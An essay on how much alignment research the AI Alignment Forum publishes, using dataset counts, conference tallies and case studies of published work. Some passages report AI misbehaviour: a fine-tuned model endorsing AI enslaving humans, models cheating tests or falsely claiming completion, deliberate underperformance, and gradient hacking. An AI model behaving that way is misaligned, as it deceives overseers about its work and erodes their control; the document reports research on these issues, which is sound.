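By August 2021 the forum had roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, well above what the 34 respondents to the beta survey had predicted. They expected to write a combined 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day, which would have come to about 1,100 posts and 3,600 comments by then.

However, they were predicting only their own writing, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they predicted it. Imports from older sites may also have inflated the totals. About 880 of the 2,000 posts would have to be imports for the rest to match the predicted rate, but the team's FAQs don't include a figure for imports.

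Comments exceeded the forecast by more than posts did. The respondents expected about 3.2 comments per post, and the actual average was 4.5. People on the forum talked to each other more than its first users had expected, unless the imported posts brought unusually long discussions with them.

### The first count across the field

The best evidence on the forum's share comes from Kirchner, Smith and colleagues' *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). They thought newcomers struggled to navigate a field that published in so many places, so they gathered as much of its work as they could into one dataset. On 21 March 2022 they copied all the forum's posts through GreaterWrong, except those tagged as events.

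| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| AI Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Posts on blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers chosen by hand | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries of other work | 420 |
| Papers and reports not on arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

The forum supplied 35% of these 6,062 items. That percentage does not mean much, because the list gives a book the same weight as a wiki entry and counts some work twice. A newsletter summary may describe a paper that is already on the list, and many of the blog posts and reports also appeared on the forum. The team also included whole blogs without removing irrelevant posts. For example, 278 of the blog posts come from Qualia Computing, which is mainly about consciousness. Kirchner and colleagues therefore limited most of their analysis to the forum and arXiv, which they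 considered the two largest sources that did not duplicate each other.

The field reportedly grew from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. The forum alone has averaged almost 580 posts a year since its beta, so "more than 400" is best read as a minimum.

The total of 2,138 is also only 138 more than the forum's team had reported seven months earlier. If both figures are right, the forum published about 0.6 posts a day over those months, a third of its earlier average. But the two totals probably aren't comparable, since the earlier one was approximate and the later one excluded events. If the slowdown was real, imported posts may have inflated the earlier average.

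### Theory on the forum, experiments on arXiv

Kirchner and colleagues sorted the articles by subject without choosing the subjects in advance. They fed the title and abstract of each article into SPECTER, a language model trained on scientific papers and the citations between them. SPECTER turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, and articles on similar subjects get similar numbers. Many forum posts have no abstract, so for those the team used the first two to five paragraphs.

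The team then divided the articles into five groups using k-means, a standard method. It starts with five points and assigns each article to the nearest one, then moves each point to the average position of its articles, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The choice of five was partly a judgement call, because more groups always fit the data more closely. The team stopped adding groups when the improvement became small. The team named each group by looking at its most prolific authors and skimming its articles.

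| Group | Articles | Main concern | Where it mostly appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Basic concepts and formal theory | Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | How to learn what people want and stop AI systems from acting against it | Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually after training by reward | arXiv |
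| AI governance | 383 | How humanity should manage the arrival of advanced AI | Forum |

Theory thus tended to appear on the forum and applied research on arXiv. This is unsurprising given the forum's history, because experimenters already had arXiv and the conferences, while people with conceptual arguments had few other places to publish them.

However, the method may exaggerate the divide. The team acknowledged on LessWrong that differences in format between papers and posts affect the numbers SPECTER produces. An abstract is a dense academic summary, unlike the opening paragraphs of a typical blog post. If SPECTER partly separated the articles by style, some groups would consist mainly of forum posts because of how they are written rather than their subject. Subject clearly mattered too, since the most common words in the agent alignment group include "reward", "policy" and "robot".

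The group sizes are not exact either. They add up to 3,201, but the forum posts and hand-picked arXiv papers total only 2,845, and the paper has no explanation for the other 356.

The five most prolific authors in the foundations group were Stuart Armstrong with 154 articles, Scott Garrabrant with 95, Abram Demski with 94, John Wentworth with 57 and a pseudonymous writer called Diffractor with 44. Those credits equal 45% of the group's articles, although some articles had more than one author. The forum's share of the field in 2022 therefore depended partly on how much a few researchers wrote.

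### The papers that seemed to vanish after 2019

In the hand-picked set, the number of arXiv papers dropped steeply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising. Researchers seemed to be abandoning papers for the forum.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed newer papers. They had started from a 2020 bibliography by Angelica Deibel and Jess Riedel, then added papers from two other bibliographies, from Rohin Shah's newsletter, and from their own reading. But many of the lists they used dated from 2020 or earlier, and they had been strict about additions to keep out irrelevant papers.

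To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from others, using most of the 707 alignment papers and most of a second set of 1,679 papers that the alignment papers cited but that were not about alignment themselves. They then ran it on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75%, which added 4,621 papers. With these included, the number of arXiv papers no longer fell after 2019 and rose about as fast as the number of forum posts.

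The team's explanation for the fall is convincing, because a list made in 2020 can't contain papers from 2021. The rise that replaced it is less certain. Given one alignment paper and one other paper at random, the team's classifier scores the alignment paper higher 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also rejected 1,000 quantum physics papers, but those are much easier to tell apart from alignment research than other AI papers are. The number of AI papers was growing quickly in these years, so a classifier that wrongly accepted a fixed percentage of them would show a rise even if alignment research had not grown.

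A more recent database also suggests that many of the 4,621 papers were not about alignment. A LessWrong user asked Anthropic's Claude models to find and read every AI safety paper written since 2020. The user began with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept those that Claude confidently judged to be about safety. This left close to 4,000 papers, fewer than the earlier classifier found for the 2022 count, even though the database also covers several later years of rapid growth. The comparison isn't exact, because the classifier also searched papers from before 2020 and the user's citation rule must have missed some relevant work.

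### From 75% to 29%

If alignment research means the forum's posts plus the arXiv papers chosen by hand, the forum's share is:

2,138 ÷ (2,138 + 707) = 75%

Adding the classifier's papers gives:

2,138 ÷ (2,138 + 707 + 4,621) = 29%

The second calculation assumes that no paper is in both arXiv sets. The paper does not report the overlap, which was probably large because the classifier searched the section of arXiv where most alignment papers appear and could have found many of the 707 again. If it found all of them, the forum's share would be 32%, so the overlap can change the result by at most three percentage points.

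The classifier's accuracy and the treatment of LessWrong both matter much more. The team collected about 28,000 LessWrong posts, but only as ordinary writing to compare with alignment research. Alignment posts that nobody had promoted to the forum did not count as alignment research. The table below shows how much the share changes under different assumptions. The fractions in the second, third and last rows are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

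| What counts, besides the forum's 2,138 posts | Other items | Forum's share |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked arXiv papers | 707 | 75% |
| Those plus a fifth of the classifier's papers | 1,631 | 57% |
| Those plus half of the classifier's papers | 3,017 | 41% |
| Those plus all of the classifier's papers | 5,328 | 29% |
| Hand-picked arXiv papers plus 5% of the LessWrong posts | 2,120 | 50% |

The 75% figure is too high, because the hand-picked set lacked recent papers and every alignment post that existed only on LessWrong. It also counts everything on the forum as research, including newsletters and requests for advice. The 29% figure is probably too low, because it includes everything the classifier found. Around half is a reasonable guess for early 2022, but the data don't support a more precise estimate.

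### A post is not a paper

In these percentages, a forum post and an arXiv paper each count as one item, although a paper usually takes much more work. Kirchner and colleagues found that most forum posts had one to four authors, while some arXiv papers had more than 60. Part of the difference came from the forum's software, which did not let every user add coauthors until 2019.

Suppose that a post takes one person a week and a paper takes four people three weeks. If the forum publishes 75 posts while arXiv publishes 25 papers, the forum has 75% of the items but only 20% of the work, because the posts took 75 person-weeks and the papers took 300.

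The forum's share can also be measured by amount of text. Volunteers have since expanded the 2022 collection into the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which contains 14,271 documents. Its description doesn't list the number of documents from each source, but the download page for StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* lists file sizes. The forum's file is 80.2 megabytes and the arXiv file is 117, so the forum has 41% of the text from the two sites. It has about 18% of the text in the whole collection, which also includes blogs, videos and selected posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum.

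These sizes are more recent than the 2022 counts, so the gap between 75% and 41% partly reflects newer material. They also leave out comments, because the software that collects the posts does not yet copy them. This makes the forum look smaller than it is, since some of its criticism and corrections exist only in the comments.

Neither measure is a good guide to quality. The user who built the database of safety papers thought most of them were not substantive and that many authors were writing to advance an academic career. The first commenter asked whether the database included LessWrong posts, saying that many were very good. Armstrong's 154 articles on foundations could have been combined into 15 long papers with the same ideas, which would have lowered the forum's share.

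### Safety papers at the conferences

A count published on LessWrong in 2026 covers conference papers, the part of the field that the forum was least likely to include. A small team with a grant from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, collected all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to assign each paper to one of four categories based on its title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

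| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences grew more than fourfold over this period, but the number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold. The 2026 total will rise further, by about 440 if NeurIPS accepts as many papers as it did in 2025 and the same percentage are about safety.

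Four subjects account for 73% of the safety papers. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers. Alignment training, or training a model to behave as its developers intend, has 457. Another 298 are about making models resistant to inputs designed to fool them, and 286 are about red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Of the remaining papers, 199 are about safeguards and 164 are about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check.

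Some subjects that alignment researchers discuss a great deal are almost absent:

| Subject | Papers, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scheming and deception by AI systems | 34 |
| Agent foundations | 27 |
| Control, or getting useful work from an AI system that may be trying to subvert its overseers | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Model organisms, or models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them | 5 |
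| Biological risk | 3 |
| AI welfare | 2 |

The conferences are missing some empirical work as well as theory, since control and model organisms are largely empirical, while agent foundations and strategy are mostly conceptual. The low numbers may be partly due to the method, which gives each paper just one subject, so a paper on control could easily be counted under monitoring or safeguards.

The team also searched the papers' full texts for links to any safety organisation, training programme or funder on a list. It found a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers it could retrieve from 2026. It estimated that it had missed about 10% of affiliations, far too few to change this result. Most of the growth therefore came from people with no visible connection to the organisations that supply the forum's members.

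A separate estimate of the field's size points the same way. It puts the number of full-time technical researchers at safety organisations at about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025. A doubling of staff cannot explain a fifteenfold rise in conference papers. (As one academic commented, the estimate leaves out people who work on safety at universities without describing themselves that way, and they probably wrote many of the extra papers.)

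The forum could lose most of its share of alignment research without losing any contributors, because many of the field's new authors had never used it.

The conference count leaves out rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, which the team recognised as a large part of safety research. The boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is vague. Someone interested only in alignment might exclude the papers on resistance to attack, red-teaming and safeguards, which would reduce the total from 2,328 to 1,545. The team published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning for every paper, so others can check the decisions, but it did not report an error rate.

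The count can't be combined with the 2022 dataset into a single series. It includes only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022, whereas Kirchner and colleagues had identified 707 alignment papers on arXiv by early 2022, including older ones. Evidently, either most alignment papers from those years never appeared at these three conferences, or the model's criteria for what belongs to the field were different.

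### The forum's share since 2022

The conference team mentioned forum posts only as something it might count in future. For LessWrong, one user's count of posts by subject gives a partial answer. It found that no main subject made up more than 30% of posts in 2021, and that posts about AI rose steeply from April 2022 and came to dominate the site. The forum may not have grown as quickly, because in 2021 only a few people regularly promoted posts to it. Unless they promoted posts much faster after 2022, the forum's share of LessWrong's writing about AI probably fell.

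The most useful data on recent work come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series. It covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts published work into about 70 research agendas. Arb Research called it shallow because the reviewers were not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

According to the review's *Methodology* page, the reviewers collected every forum post and every LessWrong post filed under AI. They also collected arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and links from several people's reading lists. A language model removed the clearly irrelevant items and suggested where the others belonged, and the reviewers went through the remaining links by hand. They started with about 3,300 links and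 kept about 800. The page also gives figures of 2,000 links collected and 700 kept, which are probably left over from an earlier draft.

The reviewers treated the forum as one of the few sites worth reading in full, which is some evidence that it still mattered in 2025. The review doesn't report how many of its 800 links lead to each site, but its data are public, so someone could count them. Some of the links clearly lead to posts, because their authors are listed under usernames such as "joshc" and "abhayesian".

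Even a complete count of the links would measure only the forum's share of the work the reviewers chose, not its share of all alignment research. The list also contains mistakes. Someone from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, found that the three outputs listed for the company's approach had working links but invented titles, and that a listed critique did not exist.

The review is more informative about subjects. The totals beside its headings add up to 826 outputs, some of which may appear under more than one heading:

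| Part of the review | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling models from their behaviour and training | 222 | 27% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 24% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 22% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems with many agents or many people's values | 62 | 8% |
| Outputs listed under individual companies | 54 | 7% |
| Other approaches | 38 | 5% |

The foundations group alone made up 31% of articles in the 2022 dataset, while theory made up 8% of the 2025 list. The two sets were compiled using different methods, so the difference is not a measured decline. But it is large enough to suggest that the kind of work the forum was best known for is now a much smaller part of the field.

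The number of links in each review rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but this can't show how fast the field is growing. The reviewers attributed the increase partly to searching more thoroughly, and estimated that the field was growing by about 20% a year.

The conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025. To grow as fast from its average of about 580 posts a year, the forum would have needed roughly 9,000 posts in 2025, or 25 a day. From the much lower rate of 0.6 posts a day, it would have needed about 3,600. Arb Research began with only 3,300 links for almost the same period, and those were supposed to include every forum post as well as papers and other LessWrong posts. If that list was anywhere near complete, the number of forum posts did not grow as fast as the number of conference papers.

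The number of posts may still have gone up. If the forum published 580 posts in 2022, its share that year would have been 92% when measured against conference safety papers alone. The table shows what that share would have been in 2025 if the number of posts had halved, stayed the same or doubled.

| Forum posts in 2025 | Conference safety papers in 2025 | Forum's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
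| 290 | 744 | 28% |
| 580 | 744 | 44% |
| 1,160 | 744 | 61% |

The percentages mean little because they compare posts with papers and leave out most preprints. But the forum's share falls in every row, even the one in which its output doubles. The growth of the conferences doesn't show that researchers have abandoned the forum, since that would require a count of the forum's posts.

The fall has probably also varied by subject. The three conferences have accepted 657 interpretability papers since 2019, and many of their authors have no reason to post on the forum. In agent foundations, the conferences have accepted only 27 papers in eight years. Before 2022, the forum published about that many theory posts every two or three months.

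## How does an experimental result reach readers now?

Experimental results now tend to reach alignment researchers through preprints and AI companies' research sites, and the forum often carries only a summary and a link. Researchers have also published results first on the forum, or posted a full version there alongside a preprint. Five prominent works from 2019 to 2026 illustrate these routes, but not how common each one is, because less prominent results may reach readers in other ways.

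### A preprint and a forum version together

The earliest of the five, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), is conceptual, so it is a useful comparison for the four experimental ones. In it, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when training will produce a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for whatever scores best on some objective. That objective may differ from the one the developers trained it on, so the model could behave well in training and pursue something else later.

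The first post of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* went up on the forum on 31 May 2019, and the preprint appeared on arXiv on 5 June. Hubinger and colleagues explain in that post that each of the five posts in the forum version corresponds to a section of the paper. Forum readers therefore missed little by not opening the preprint, which mainly gave academics a single document to cite. MIRI's page for the paper lists arXiv, the forum and LessWrong as places to read it, but no journal or conference.

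The sequence gave each section its own comment thread. In the first thread, a commenter doubted that a model's internal objective matters if one knows what its behaviour seems to aim at. A tree behaves as if it wants as much sun as possible, and describing it this way helps to predict a good deal about it, although nothing inside it is searching. A co-author replied that knowing the mechanism helps to predict when such a description will fail. For example, a model that plans using a faulty picture of its surroundings will probably miss its objective wherever the picture is wrong. They agreed that most of the paper's concerns would still apply without the distinction.

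Shah's comment on the sequence was much more critical than the part Habryka later used to attract donors. Shah thought the framework was too narrow and relied on the doubtful assumption that a trained network contains something like a search program. Shah had seen people respond to advances by asking "but what about mesa optimization", the paper's term for the problem, even when the advances were useful for other reasons.

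Academic citations reflected little of this influence at first. When the sequence came up in LessWrong's annual review, a reviewer who worked with Hubinger found only 8 citations on Google Scholar but 62 forum posts that linked to it, not counting the sequence itself. Linking to a post takes less effort than writing a paper that cites it, so the two numbers aren't equivalent. Still, a hiring committee that looked only at citations would have thought almost nobody had read the work.

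### Publishing on the forum first

*Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to change a language model's behaviour without retraining it. The method adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations while it writes.

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. To make the model GPT-2-XL more loving, the researchers did the following:

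1. They ran the model on the word "Love" and recorded its activations just before layer 6.
2. They did the same with "Hate" and subtracted the second set of activations from the first.
3. They multiplied the difference by 5 and added it at the same layer while the model read "I hate you because".

If h is the model's normal activations, h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two words, and c is the strength of the effect, the new activations are:

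h + c × (h₊ − h₋)

The ordinary model continued the sentence by calling the person a coward. The steered model called them wonderful.

The researchers published this in a long post on 13 May 2023. According to GreaterWrong's page on *Activation Engineering*, the post received 439 points and 98 comments on LessWrong. The Alignment Forum shows only 63 comments, so readers there miss about a third of the discussion.

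The post was mostly examples. The researchers said they had picked most of them as the best of three attempts, and the opening example as the best of 30. They also included failures. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" produced rather unloving text, and after an hour of trying they had not found a vector that made the model speak French.

#### What the paper added

The preprint followed on 20 August, 99 days after the post. The group then posted a linkpost on the forum, *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, which credits David Udell with the LessWrong post they based the paper on. Monte MacDiarmid ran more experiments and Gavin Leech was the technical writer. Leech's page for the paper records 190 hours of Leech's own work on it, or nearly five full-time weeks, and that extra work is one reason a researcher might be content with a post.

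The new experiments were more systematic. The group activated a "weddings" vector and measured how well the model predicted text in 300,000 web documents, half of which mentioned weddings. Its predictions improved on sentences about weddings and got no worse on unrelated ones. With the vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of the model's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. The vector barely changed the model's answers on a general-knowledge test. Steering also slowed larger models proportionally less than smaller ones, so the method should remain practical as models grow.

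These tests mostly supported the post, but the group weakened its claims because of later ones. The October 2024 arXiv version of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) reports the best results so far at making text less toxic and at turning negative text positive. An expanded version for the ICLR 2025 conference withdraws this claim. On one standard set of prompts, steering reduced toxicity by 20%, while the best rival method reduced it by 29%. On text from /pol/, a notoriously offensive message board, the figures were 6% and 37%. Steering also made the /pol/ completions much less fluent, raising their score from 19.3 to 48.0 on a scale where lower is better.

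Turner and colleagues explain that stronger methods had since appeared and that the /pol/ tests showed their own method was less reliable than it had seemed. Someone who reads only the arXiv version will get an outdated impression of the method. Leech's page still lists the work as a preprint. A follow-up had already passed peer review by then. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, averaged the difference over many pairs of examples instead of using a single pair, and appeared in the proceedings of ACL 2024, a conference on language processing.

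#### What happened in the comments

Commenters on the original post did their own research, and one found a French vector. The commenter took three sentences from Wikipedia, made versions that began in English and switched to French at different points, and subtracted the activations for the all-English sentences. Adding the resulting vectors made a small version of GPT-2 write something like French, though it made little sense. One of the post's authors then tried the vectors on GPT-2-XL, which also switched to French quickly when they were added at layer 20. The author was cautious about this result because the vectors were so strong that they had probably overwritten most of what the model was processing.

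Another commenter tested the claim that "Love" works better with "Hate" subtracted. In a blind comparison, they judged "Love" alone to be more loving 15 times and the pair 12 times, and found no difference in coherence. The author replied that the claim came from early testing and that there was no experiment to cite. A third commenter explained why a very large vector sometimes leaves the output readable. The model rescales its activations before each step, so later layers can hardly change the result at positions where the vector is far larger than everything else, and the other positions receive only the rescaled version. The main text of the ICLR version includes none of these three findings.

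The longest argument was about earlier research. A machine learning researcher wanted a fuller comparison with a paper on steering models by adding and subtracting changes to their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The researcher had at first overlooked most of the post's literature review because of its formatting, and Habryka thought the review was adequate. Another academic said they couldn't tell whether the two methods were basically the same, and that LessWrong should worry about its standards if only one person raised the question. The post's authors reorganised the review and explained that their method doesn't change the weights and needs no extra training. The ICLR version has a table that separates methods in the same way.

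This exchange served some of the purposes of a conference review, and the authors responded within days. But some readers still wanted a paper. A commenter from DeepMind reported that a reading group there had discussed the post and wondered why it wasn't on arXiv. The authors were already preparing a preprint.

#### An interim report that others finished

Research on sparse autoencoders also began on the forum, but other people published the most complete results elsewhere. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept.

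The autoencoder learns by minimising two penalties. If x is the model's activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and fᵢ is how strongly it uses feature i, the total penalty is:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and the researcher chooses λ to balance them. According to Arb Research, the eventual aim is to find the features that correspond to deception and other misbehaviour.

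In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge used the forum to publish an interim report on a method for finding features in neural networks. They tested it mainly on artificial data, where they knew which features it ought to find. Sharkey then worked with Hoagy Cunningham and others on a preprint that applied the method to real language models. They put it on arXiv in September 2023, and ICLR accepted it for its 2024 conference. In October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a much more detailed study of a similar method, on the company's site.

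The forum suited the interim report, which had a promising idea but incomplete evidence. Conference reviewers would probably have asked for more experiments, and other researchers would have had to wait longer to try the method. By late 2023, however, readers had to look on arXiv or to Anthropic for the best evidence.

### Linking to a finished paper

The fourth work, *Emergent Misalignment*, reached LessWrong as a finished paper. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. For example, it gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans.

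Betley and colleagues published the paper and the LessWrong post at almost the same time, in February 2025. They told LessWrong readers that the post was a linkpost containing only the paper's abstract and introduction. They linked to a Twitter thread and a project website for the rest, and to a separate post suggesting follow-up experiments. Readers therefore had to go elsewhere for most of the evidence, whereas the *Risks from Learned Optimization* sequence had included its whole argument.

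*Emergent Misalignment* went through three kinds of review in less than a year. A version appeared at an ICLR workshop in spring 2025. Betley and colleagues sent an extended version to *Nature* on 18 April and gave a 15-minute talk on the research at ICML on 15 July. *Nature* accepted the extended version on 19 November and published it online on 14 January 2026.

The article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), starts from the original experiment, in which the team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers all contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions, up from zero. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time. Models trained on secure code did not behave like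 this, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The team therefore suspected that the effect depends on the intention the training examples imply.

The *Nature* version added experiments on how the misalignment develops during training. The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it every 10 training steps. Models trained on insecure and secure code began to differ in their misalignment after about 40 steps. By then they already differed in the kind of code they wrote, and the insecure models kept improving at their task afterward. Stopping the training early is therefore unlikely to produce a model that has learned the task but avoided the misalignment.

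The team also tested a base model, which hasn't had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. It answered every question with code, so the team put the questions inside a small web program. The base model still gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code. This rules out the popular explanation that the effect depends on how companies train their assistants.

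The main finding appeared on LessWrong in February, almost 11 months before it appeared in *Nature*. The *Nature* version added better evidence about its causes and a summary of other groups' findings. Some of those groups had also been posting on LessWrong. One of their research updates, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes models that give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. To produce them, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects.

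A LessWrong user commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also objected to calling the misalignment "broad", arguing that it crossed from one topic to another but mostly stayed within requests for open-ended advice. The reply was that this depended on the definition of "broad". The objection is reasonable, since researchers chose the test questions and a different set could give a very different rate of misalignment.

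In this case the formal criticism is public too, because *Nature*'s *Peer Review File* contains every referee's report and the authors' replies. The first report begins with a summary of the main result and the controls, whereas the LessWrong user could discuss a single word without summarising the paper first. Researchers also discuss new papers on Twitter, and Arb Research read a year of posts there for its 2025 review. LessWrong and the forum were nearly the only places to look for public criticism of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but readers can now find criticism of a well-known result elsewhere too.

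### The companies' own sites

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues at Anthropic published the fifth work, *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, on a lab research site in early 2026. In it, AI agents do alignment research by trying to improve a score that people have chosen. The score measures how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

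OpenAI researchers introduced the score, called "performance gap recovered", in 2023. Suppose a weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a strong model trained on the correct answers gets 80%. If the strong model gets 75% when it learns from the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap:

(75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75

A number like this lets agents run many experiments and immediately see which ones worked. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote the paper, had led the 2022 count of alignment research in which the forum was the largest single source.

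Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, soon criticized this approach in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They use Wen and colleagues' study as an example of an early stage of automation, when people still set the targets. They expect agents to later begin inventing their own measures. If those measures have flaws that people can't easily see, every study that relies on them will inherit the flaws.

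Part of their argument came from the forum. They cite a short note about tasks that are unsafe to verify, which Charlie Griffin posted there in April 2026. A programmer can run code to see if it works, but nobody can safely give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would. Griffin also contributed substantially to the paper. So in 2026 the forum was still a place to publish an argument first, even though the experiment that the argument bears on had appeared on Anthropic's site.

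Google DeepMind's safety researchers have had a blog since 2018. Anthropic's interpretability team started Transformer Circuits in December 2021 and uses it to publish long papers with interactive figures, along with short updates on unfinished work. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog was running by late 2024 and is for research notes and early findings that don't justify a full paper. OpenAI opened its alignment research blog in December 2025 for notes and technical pieces that don't suit the company's main site.

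These purposes overlap with the forum's. Researchers with a promising but unfinished result once had few places to publish it, but those at the largest companies now have their own sites. Besides Wen and colleagues' study, Bowkis and colleagues cite three posts from the Alignment Science Blog. One presents Petri, a tool for testing models automatically, and another shows that AI models doing research can subtly underperform on purpose. The sites also publish conceptual work, such as the third post, which offers a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans.

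Forum posts appear on LessWrong automatically, but somebody has to copy lab posts to the forum, and how much they copy varies. Google DeepMind's researchers have sometimes posted the full text. In March 2025, for example, its interpretability team reported on both its blog and the forum that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler methods on a practical task, and that the team would give them lower priority. Conferences often have little interest in negative results, but this one could save other forum readers months of work. Anthropic's researchers have more often posted a summary and a link, and the interactive figures in Transformer Circuits papers would be difficult to reproduce on the forum.

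A copy on the forum is most useful for discussion. Transformer Circuits sometimes publishes invited comments from researchers at other organizations, but uninvited critics have to reply on another site. The LessWrong team gave the need for a place to discuss research as a reason for building the forum in 2018, when company blogs published far less alignment research than they do now.

Companies publish some experimental results only in system cards, the long documents they release with new models. Bowkis and colleagues take two of their examples of misbehaviour from these. On impossible programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Forum readers will come across such findings only if somebody writes about them.

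### Where one paper's references lead

The reference list in Bowkis and colleagues' paper gives a rough idea of where alignment researchers find what they cite. It has 35 entries, sorted here by the link or journal given for each:

| Venue | Dated 2024 or earlier | Dated 2025 or 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Journals | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| AI companies' sites | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| The forum or LessWrong | 3 | 2 | 5 |
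| Other websites, blogs and reports | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| **Total** | **19** | **16** | **35** |

Nearly half of the recent references are to the companies' sites, while none of the older ones are. All five references to the forum or LessWrong are to conceptual work, such as Hubinger's 2019 post on gradient hacking, the idea that a model might influence its own training. This fits the pattern in the five works above, where experiments appeared on company sites and arguments on the forum.

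However, a single bibliography is weak evidence. The paper is about automating alignment research, and Anthropic has published a lot on that subject, so six of the seven company references are to Anthropic. Personal connections also affect what gets cited. Jan Leike of Anthropic gave feedback on the paper and is an author of seven of the works it cites, a fifth of the list. A paper on agent foundations or fairness would cite very different work.

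The categories are also unreliable. None of the references mention a conference, though some of the arXiv papers had appeared at one. *AI Control*, for example, was at ICML in 2024. Recent work may also look more informal than older work because some of it has not had time to get through review.

Five of the 35 references are from the forum and LessWrong. Even if the 35 were a random sample of everything alignment researchers cite, the true share could plausibly be from about 6% to 29%. A useful estimate would require collecting the references from dozens of papers by unconnected groups and checking each work's later publication by hand.

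## What do its operators and users now want the forum to be?

The forum's operators have not settled on a purpose for it since 2023, when Habryka, who leads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, considered renaming it, starting a broader forum or closing it. They have done none of these. In late 2026 the forum works much as it did in 2021 and seems to get little attention from its operators. It depends on donations to Lightcone, which also runs LessWrong. Some users want more distance between the two sites, and others want a new place somewhere between them.

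### Changing accounts of its purpose

Habryka presented the forum in 2018 as a new hub for the field. The 2021 FAQ was more ambitious, describing the forum as a single hub where researchers could discuss "all ideas" about aligning very powerful AI, from technical models of agents to strategy. The team hoped the forum would be the leading place to publish and discuss alignment work, and so serve as "the archive and library of the field".

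In 2023 Habryka wrote that the forum "was never intended as the central place for all AI Alignment discussion". He wrote that nearly everyone working on alignment had read Yudkowsky's Sequences when the forum opened, and that the goal was just to have a public place to discuss the subject.

Habryka's comment is hard to reconcile with the 2021 FAQ, since a field's foremost place for publication and discussion would ordinarily be called central. It is easier to reconcile with the 2018 aim. The team then counted only 50 to 100 people in the field, so any public place that most of them used would have been the central one, even if nobody had planned it. Once there were several times as many researchers, the team would have had to work much harder to keep the forum central, and by 2023 Habryka no longer wanted to do that.

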